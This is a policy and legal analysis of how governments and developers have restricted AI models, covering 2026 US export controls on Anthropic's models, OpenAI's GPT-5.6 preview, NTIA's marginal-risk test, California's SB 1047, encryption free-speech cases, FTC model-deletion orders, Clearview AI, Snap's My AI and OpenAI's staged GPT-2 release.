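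Lutnick's second legal ground, the regulation on military intelligence, concerns a short list of countries, but the letter restricted users from every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground.

On 18 June 2026, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether it had consulted other agencies and the public, as the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other available models had the same abilities, whether the department had first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, and what would end the restriction. Lutnick withdrew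 the controls 12 days after the letter.

No court has answered any of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 act and other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It dropped the case after the models became available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note by its law firm, Spencer Fane.

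Anthropic won a related case on 27 August, when a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The ruling lends some support to the suspicion that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. But it concerned a different measure under a different law, so it does not settle whether Commerce may require a licence for the use of a model.

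### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models in a limited preview. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's "request". Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* that about 20 companies got access and that the government had approved each one, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which companies were taking part.

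The preview lasted 13 days. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the wider launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and that the general release was planned for 9 July.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to selected partners | Not yet released |
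| 12 June | Off worldwide | Off worldwide | Not yet released |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for more than 100 American organisations | Preview for about 20 companies |
| 1 July | Open to the public again | Free of the licence requirement | Still in preview |
| 9 July | Open to the public | Open to selected partners | General release |

This was a regulator's request, as the term is used for the European cases. It is better documented than most because OpenAI itself attributed the limit to the government. The request caused at most 13 days of delay. Axios reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release anyway, but had not expected the government to approve individual customers.

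The executive order did not require any of this. The agencies had until the beginning of August to design the voluntary framework, which provided only for early government access and a joint choice of early partners. It gave the government no power to decide when the public would get a model. OpenAI agreed to the limits without the government having to send it a letter, two weeks after Commerce had shown what it could do to a competitor. Google had similarly postponed Bard soon after Italy acted against ChatGPT.

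OpenAI objected publicly, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. But it accepted the limits as the quickest route to a general release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 as better at helping people find and repair weaknesses than at carrying out complete attacks.

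### Control by letter

Neither company objects to government involvement in principle, but both mainly wanted rules they could know in advance. Anthropic wrote in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. Amodei had called for such a power in an essay shortly before the letter arrived.

Outside critics focused on the lack of any option between inaction and a shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the order hurt allies. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days. The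 order also barred foreign defenders and AI safety institutes from using the models, though they had reason to study them.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, even if it proves disproportionate, and rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts support him on the second point, since American users also lost the models and the restrictions lasted less than three weeks.

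Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could take a more orderly approach by publishing a control in the temporary category it used for geospatial software in 2020, once it knows which technical features concern it. Every developer would then know the threshold, and the control would apply to all companies equally and expire unless BIS renewed it. But it would not settle whether BIS can control the remote use of a model, and weights that a developer had already published would probably remain exempt.

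## The American debate over restricting open model weights

American export rules largely exempted published weights, so restricting open-weights releases would have required a new rule. The United States considered several in 2023 and 2024 but adopted none. President Biden made developers of the largest models report to the government, the Commerce Department advised against restrictions for the time being, and California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models.

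### The duty to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

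Until officials settled on more precise criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Companies had to report:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept the weights secure
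- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

Until the government issued its planned guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had run for certain dangers, including biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

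The order set no waiting period and gave no official the power to refuse a release, so a developer that had reported its model could publish the weights at any time. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

### The NTIA's test of marginal risk

Biden's order also asked for a report on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, invited comments in February 2024 and received 332. In July it published its answer, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which judges open models by their "marginal" risks and benefits. A risk or benefit is marginal only if it meets three conditions:

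- It is greater when the weights are public than when the developer keeps them closed.
- It is greater than the risk or benefit from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
- It goes beyond what models with published weights have already made possible.

Suppose a new open model can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. If a search engine gives the same explanation, the model does not meet the second condition. If people have already downloaded another model that can explain it, the new model does not meet the third condition, and withholding it would achieve little.

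NTIA found that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but it did not rule out future ones.

Instead, it recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. It also recommended that officials track how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, a period the agency called the "policymaking runway". The agency admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

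Restrictions would be justified once significant evidence showed that the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. The government might then allow the public to use a model only through the developer's servers, require a licence before release, or forbid public access. The report illustrates the decision with a grid for weapons. One axis shows how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, and the other shows how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with unregulated materials from a specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If that person needed materials that the law already controlled tightly, the government would not need to act. The agency offered the grid as a template, not as proposed policy.

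The agency acknowledged a practical weakness in the test. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so they may be able to prove that a model is too dangerous to publish only after it has been published. The agency's solution was to treat the best closed models as an early warning of what open models would soon be able to do. This works only if closed models stay ahead and someone outside the companies that develop them can test them in time.

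### Voluntary testing before release

The US AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, was meant to do some of this testing. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

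No test is known to have delayed a launch. The companies had agreed to the tests voluntarily, and the institute could not forbid a release. Either company may have privately delayed a model because of a result, but neither announced doing so. Both companies also kept the weights of their leading models closed, so the agreements covered no major open release, though they did provide early warning about open models.

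### California's SB 1047

On the day the institute announced its agreements, the California legislature finished passing a much stronger bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature (2024)). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had described an earlier version as aimed at models so advanced that none was yet known to exist.

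The bill would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main critical harms were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it

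Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, which resembles the second condition in the NTIA's test.

Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, test the model and add safeguards before release, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They would not have needed the state's approval to launch. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules and asked a court for an injunction, which might have stopped a release. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that had just crossed the threshold, that would have been about $10 million or $30 million.

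The bill did not ban open weights. It required developers to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not other copies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a "kill switch".

The release ban also covered the risk from "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and many altered ones. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards through fine-tuning, so a developer planning to publish a covered model would have had to consider how dangerous it would be without them. The final text was badly drafted on this point because, read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, and people can remove safeguards for far less. The June version had no such minimum.

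Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and warned against holding back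 innovation.

Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous too implies that the law should cover more models, while his complaint about basic functions calls for a narrower law. But he had a point about size. A state agency could change the bill's computing threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million minimum. NTIA had also noted that a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed a Llama 2 model with 70 billion on several benchmarks.

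Newsom's message does not mention open weights, so the veto was not a decision in their favour. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said the state might need its own law if Congress did nothing. A year later he signed SB 53, which left out the release ban. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

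### The case for restriction and the case against

The best argument for restriction is that a developer cannot undo an open release, a point NTIA accepts. The French company Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls distribution. After an open release, the developer also can no longer monitor how people use the model.

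*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) proposes requiring government approval before powerful models are released, much as the government certifies aircraft and licenses nuclear reactors. The requirement would cover hosted models as well as open weights. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, made a more general argument for acting early: "Let's not wait for something bad to happen" (quoted by Engadget). In its analysis of a later bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that if AI abilities improve suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the harm.

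Opponents of restriction emphasise what the public would lose. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, argued in its comments to the NTIA that open models are likely to bring many of the benefits of open-source software (CDT (2024)). The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) welcomed the agency's attention to competition, innovation and research. In August 2026 Microsoft published a letter on open weights that made a similar case and added that open models extend American technological leadership (Microsoft (2026)).

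Open weights have fairly concrete benefits for competition and research. A small company can build on a published model without paying to train its own, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' data to the developer. University researchers can look for flaws in a model and study how it works inside, which outsiders can do only to a limited extent through a company's interface. U.S. restrictions might also fail to prevent harm because, as NTIA points out, the risks will remain if developers in other countries publish equally capable models.

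The two sides disagree mainly about how much evidence to require before restricting a release. The permanence of a release isn't evidence that a particular model is dangerous. In mid-2024 the NTIA found little sign that open models added much risk, so a general ban that year would have been hard to justify. But the argument for caution gets stronger as models improve, because a mistaken release can't be reversed, whereas a mistaken delay only postpones access by some months. The government had not required testing of the most capable models before their developers published the weights, though this would have been much less burdensome than a ban.

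### The encryption cases

Any ban on publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government used export controls to restrict encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and wrote it out as source code, and later added instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the paper, the code or the instructions. After he sued, the department said the paper had never needed a licence.

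In 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules treated putting encryption software on the internet as an export if foreigners could get it. The rules also excluded encryption software from the exemption for published software, which now protects open weights. People could generally send printed source code abroad without a licence, but they needed one to send the same code on a floppy disk.

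The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was controlling what the code did, not what it expressed, but the majority replied that code does not lose First Amendment protection just because it can also make a computer do something.

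The licensing system was therefore a "prior restraint", a rule that stops people from speaking until an official allows it. American courts accept such rules only in narrow circumstances, and this one failed for three reasons:

- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, with no clearer standard to limit them.
- They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but after a referral there was no deadline.
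- An applicant who lost could not appeal to a court.

The judges allowed an exception where the government proves that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, but the government had not tried to prove that in this case.

The ruling never became binding precedent. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, but the government settled first and let Bernstein post his code (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Other courts still followed much of its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court applied the First Amendment to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs but upheld an order against distributing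 the code, because the order targeted what the program did.

### Whether weights are speech

In comments to the NTIA in 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla relied on these cases to warn that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights violate the First Amendment.

Rozenshtein thinks the comparison with source code fails. A programmer can read source code and learn an idea from it, while weights are billions of numbers that even a specialist cannot understand without running or analysing the model. That makes them more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program. He accepts that weights might count as scientific data, but argues that people mainly use them to make a computer do something. He allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest against regulation.

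The *Bernstein* ruling does not settle the comparison with object code, because the appeals court expressly declined, in a footnote, to say whether object code is protected speech. Mark and Scher incorrectly describe the court as having decided that it is not.

Rozenshtein's argument is convincing for a company that publishes a model so that customers can build products with it, but less so for researchers who study the weights to learn how a model works and share them so that others can check the results. A court might protect sharing among researchers and still allow limits on general distribution, as in the DVD case.

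Mark and Scher also expect courts to leave weights unprotected, though they think the algorithms behind a model probably are protected. Even if weights were speech, they believe a system of government approval could survive if it had proper procedural safeguards. The flaws in the encryption rules suggest that these would be clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court. Mark and Scher add that Congress would have to pass a new law first, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such a power under an old one.

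Constitutional concerns probably weren't the main reason the United States adopted no restrictions in 2024. The NTIA mentioned the free speech argument but based its advice on the lack of evidence, and Newsom did not raise it in his veto. The question became more urgent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by letter. Soon afterwards Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, called First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI, predicted that courts would decide the dispute, and asked who outside the AI companies would have the right to sue (quoted in thezvi, *The Once And Future Fable #5*).

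## Orders to delete or switch off models already in use

Before the United States began debating limits on open weights, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had made companies agree to destroy finished models. Privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia ordered Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, to delete the data it held on their residents. Most of these systems recognised faces, and their owners had usually been running them for years before an authority acted. Britain's privacy regulator came close to switching off Snap's chatbot, My AI, but closed the case without an order.

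### The American deletion remedy

A company that trains a model on unlawfully obtained data can delete the data and keep the model. X did much the same in 2024, when it ended the Irish case over Grok by deleting users' posts, without having to withdraw or retrain Grok. The FTC's remedy, often called algorithmic disgorgement, requires the company to destroy the model as well.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* dates the remedy's first use to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data. In earlier settlements, the FTC had let Google and Facebook keep face-recognition technology they had improved with illegally obtained data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the new approach "an important course correction" (Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition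 surveillance tech dangerous*).

Between 2021 and 2023, the FTC sought to make Everalbum, WW International and Rite Aid delete models, and all three companies settled. The settlements are binding, but no court in these cases had to decide whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to destroy a model.

### Everalbum

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app installed by about 12 million people. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, face recognition was on by default, and users outside the EU and three American states could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum nevertheless implied on a help page that these users had chosen to turn it on. It also told users that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but until at least October 2019 it kept the photos indefinitely.

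Between 2017 and 2019 Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public images to make four training datasets. It discarded the technology it developed with the first two datasets and submitted the technology from the third to a US government agency for accuracy tests. It used the technology from the fourth in its app and in the face recognition it sold to businesses under the name Paravision, for purposes such as security and access control.

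Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of its Ever app. This included the fourth version of its face recognition technology, even though Everalbum had built it only with photos from users who had agreed to face recognition. The pop-up message had asked those users about creating albums, not about training a commercial product. The order went further than the two charges, which concerned misleading statements to users rather than the training itself.

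Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and 90 days to delete the models, along with any numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent. It had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* notes that the company paid no fine. The FTC also did not ban it from face recognition. Everalbum could train new models on users' photos if it first explained the purpose clearly and got their express consent.

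The company closed the Ever app in September 2020, before the FTC announced the case. When the FTC finalised the settlement in May 2021, the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. A year later the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported that it had sent the FTC all the required statements on time. It was still selling face recognition, which it said it had trained only on public datasets, photos of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers abroad.

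The company therefore lost some models under the order but stayed in business. The only public evidence that it complied is its own account. To check that account, an outsider would need the training records of the newer models, since a company could use an old model to help build a new one before deleting the old one.

### WW and Rite Aid

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. American law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data online from children under 13. The FTC alleged that Kurbo's sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13. Hundreds of them later corrected their birth dates in the app but could still use it. WW also kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked the company to delete it.

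In the settlement, which a court approved on 3 March 2022, WW agreed to pay $1.5 million. It had to delete the data of children whose parents had not consented and destroy any models or algorithms built with unlawfully collected data. It could still offer the app but could keep a child's data for no more than a year after the child last used it. WW also had to confirm to the FTC in writing that it had destroyed the data (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022).

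WW may not have had any model to destroy. JD Supra's *No Time to Weight and Watch* found no indication of whether algorithms were involved, or which ones. The FTC may have included the clause as a precaution, or to establish that the remedy also applied under the children's privacy rules.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, was different because it concerned mainly how the company used face recognition. Rite Aid ran the technology in hundreds of stores between October 2012 and July 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. The system wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, according to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023). The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, enforced standards for image quality,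 trained its staff properly or considered whether errors would affect some groups more than others (Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology*). Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled in December 2023.

Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos it had used in its face recognition system, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them. It also had to tell third parties to delete such material, according to Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid's 'Reckless' Use*. Unlike Everalbum and WW, it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition in its stores and online shops. Rite Aid had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, so the ban prevented its return rather than switching it off. The company went into liquidation in 2025, less than halfway through the ban. There is no known public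 account of what WW or Rite Aid deleted.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI collects pictures of faces from public websites, without asking the people pictured for consent, and turns each one into a set of numbers that describes the face. Its database holds tens of billions of images, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A client, typically a police force, uploads a photo and receives similar faces, with related data that can help identify the person.

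Privacy authorities began acting in 2020. Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada that July, during a joint investigation by the federal and three provincial authorities. Most of the formal orders followed in 2021 and 2022.

| Authority | Date | Order | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | November 2021 | Stop collecting Australians' images and destroy those it held | None |
| British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec | December 2021 | Stop collecting residents' images without consent and delete those it held | None |
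| Italy | March 2022 | Stop processing and delete the data | €20 million |
| Britain | May 2022 | Stop collecting British residents' data and delete it | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | Stop processing and delete the data | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | Stop processing and delete the data | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | End the violations | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continuing |

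These authorities had little leverage over Clearview. The company has no presence in Britain and no clients among British police forces, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out, and it was in a similar position in the EU. They could not seize local assets or threaten to cut off paying customers, and American courts do not generally enforce foreign governments' fines. Italy's data protection authority had far more influence over OpenAI a year later, because OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian users. Australia's privacy commissioner announced in August 2024 that she would not pursue Clearview further.

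Clearview also had a strong reason to resist. It argued in court that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That may be an exaggeration, but nobody can reliably tell from a photograph where its subject lives, so Clearview might have to delete many other people to remove one country's residents.

### The British rulings on jurisdiction

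Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO, Britain's data protection authority, had lacked the power to issue the fine or the order. The tribunal held that the GDPR did not cover Clearview's work because the company served only law enforcement and national security agencies outside Britain and the EU, and their contractors (DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025)).

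The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision on 6 October 2025. The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, but the judges read this exclusion as covering only matters that member states have reserved to themselves, so a private company is not exempt merely because it serves foreign states.

A foreign company without customers in Britain can still fall under British data protection law if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people there. The Upper Tribunal interpreted monitoring broadly, holding that it can include automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use, even if no human is watching. The law also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by its clients. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine and the order were justified.

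Clearview then got permission to appeal again, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A three-day Court of Appeal hearing on whether the ICO had been entitled to impose the fine began on 19 October 2026, more than four years after the fine. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, gives the company's arguments as described by its opponent, the campaign group Privacy International. Clearview denies that it monitors people itself, that its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and that the law applies to services for foreign states. Privacy International argues that Clearview must lose if the court finds that it monitors people itself, because the company claims no exemption for its own activities.

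Developers of chatbots are much less likely to escape this way, because the GDPR also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain or the EU. In the Snap case, the ICO found that British law applied because of Snap's London office or its British subsidiary, and that offering My AI to people in Britain would have been enough on its own.

### The near miss over Snap's My AI

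The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes the order the regulator had planned in its preliminary notice of October 2023. Snap would have had to stop processing British users' data for My AI until it had redone its impact assessment and the ICO had confirmed in writing that the new assessment complied with the law.

Snap dated its first assessment 24 February 2023, three days before it launched My AI for paying subscribers. It met the ICO on 20 April, the day after it opened the chatbot to all British users. When the ICO informally asked to see the assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". The ICO then issued a formal demand and had received four complete versions of it by early June.

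All four versions rated each risk briefly, without explanation. They also recorded a high remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17, which should have obliged Snap to consult the ICO before launch.

The ICO changed its mind mainly because of a fifth assessment, which Snap submitted on 22 November 2023, almost seven weeks after the preliminary notice. Snap now described in detail how it and its suppliers used people's data, considered how a chatbot might lead users to reveal more sensitive information, and gave reasons for its risk ratings. It also listed measures for teenagers, such as telling the model when a user was under 18 so it could adapt its answers. The planned order was meant to obtain an adequate assessment, so the ICO had no grounds to issue it once Snap had provided one.

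The ICO also dropped its provisional finding that Snap should have consulted it. Snap said it had written "high" by mistake when it meant to record a medium risk to teenagers. The ICO accepted this, partly because a senior executive had signed a witness statement, though it observed that the mistake had gone unnoticed in four versions of a supposedly rigorous assessment. The conclusion was generous to Snap, since the written record supported the provisional finding.

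Snap also made small changes to My AI. In December 2023 it revised the notice shown to first-time users, after an earlier version had lost its warning against sharing sensitive information. It later let parents turn the chatbot off for their children.

My AI stayed online throughout, including for almost nine months before Snap had an assessment that satisfied the ICO. The decision covers compliance only from 22 November 2023, so it is not a finding that the original launch was lawful. When the ICO (2024) closed the case, it warned companies to deal with data protection risks before bringing generative AI to market.

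### Do these cases count as blocked releases?

A deletion order can count as a block even if it came after release, because deletion can affect a model more permanently than suspension. It counts only if it ended or restricted the model's availability outside its developer, and many of these orders did not.

| Case | Count as a block? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Yes, in a count of all AI models | The FTC's binding order permanently barred the company from offering models it had released to businesses |
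| WW | No | It is unclear whether a model existed, and the app could stay available |
| Rite Aid | No | The ban applied to one user of the technology, and other companies could still release and buy such systems |
| Clearview in Canada | Yes, in a count of all AI models | The company withdrew its service during the investigation, and the provinces later issued orders |
| Clearview in Europe and Australia | Only in a count of orders issued | The orders had little visible effect, and the company had hardly any service there to withdraw |
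| Snap | No | The ICO never issued a final order, and the chatbot stayed available |

Everalbum is the less certain of the two positive cases, because the company may have stopped selling the affected models before the order. It still counts because the order made their withdrawal permanent.

Neither case belongs in a count limited to general-purpose models. Snap's My AI ran on OpenAI's models through an API, so even a final order against Snap would have shut down only that product and left the models available elsewhere.

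No Western authority is known to have ordered a developer to delete a general-purpose model before 2025, although the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that this could be proportionate. Such an order would cost the developer far more than Everalbum lost, because retraining a leading model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

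## GPT-2 and other models developers held back for safety

Developers have also held models back themselves for fear of harm. The best-documented delay is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in four stages over almost nine months. Google, Meta and OpenAI later withheld image and voice models for similar reasons, and OpenAI and Anthropic held back language models in 2026.

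### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue the text for a page or more, though it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, reported that about half of the model's attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable.

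OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It published a research paper and a model less than a tenth the size of the full one, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped the delay would initially limit the number of organisations able to publish such a model and give AI researchers time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but did not promise to release the full model. The plan for a "staged release" came only in May, when, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its stance.

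### The four stages

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, gives the model sizes and the release timeline.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text and a simple detector |
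| August | 774 million | The first version of the report and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the updated report |

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the full weights.

From May, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers. Four institutions became partners:

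- Cornell University studied whether people believe news stories written by GPT-2.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still detect GPT-2's text after someone has trained the model further on a special topic.

The Cornell results gave the strongest support for the final release. People rated the credibility of the stories at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote that it was more inclined to publish the full model because the last increase was so small.

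The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate in real use.

OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it compared the full version with the one already public. The NTIA later used much the same reasoning in its test of marginal risk. But in a staged release, each stage raises the baseline for the next, so small steps can add up to a large one that nobody has assessed as a whole. OpenAI also never specified in advance which finding would have stopped the release.

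OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing ways to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that they were writing code or carrying out their plans, and most showed little technical understanding. OpenAI thought media coverage of its own announcement had prompted these discussions, which had declined by mid-May, so the announcement may have drawn attention to the misuses the company feared.

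This is limited evidence that an immediate release would have been harmless, because the people on those forums did not have the full model. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not easily observe skilled groups such as state agencies, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

### Copies by outsiders

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Some of the groups held their models back too. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He acknowledged in an *Addendum* that his copy performed significantly worse than the original, so he gave up little by withholding it.

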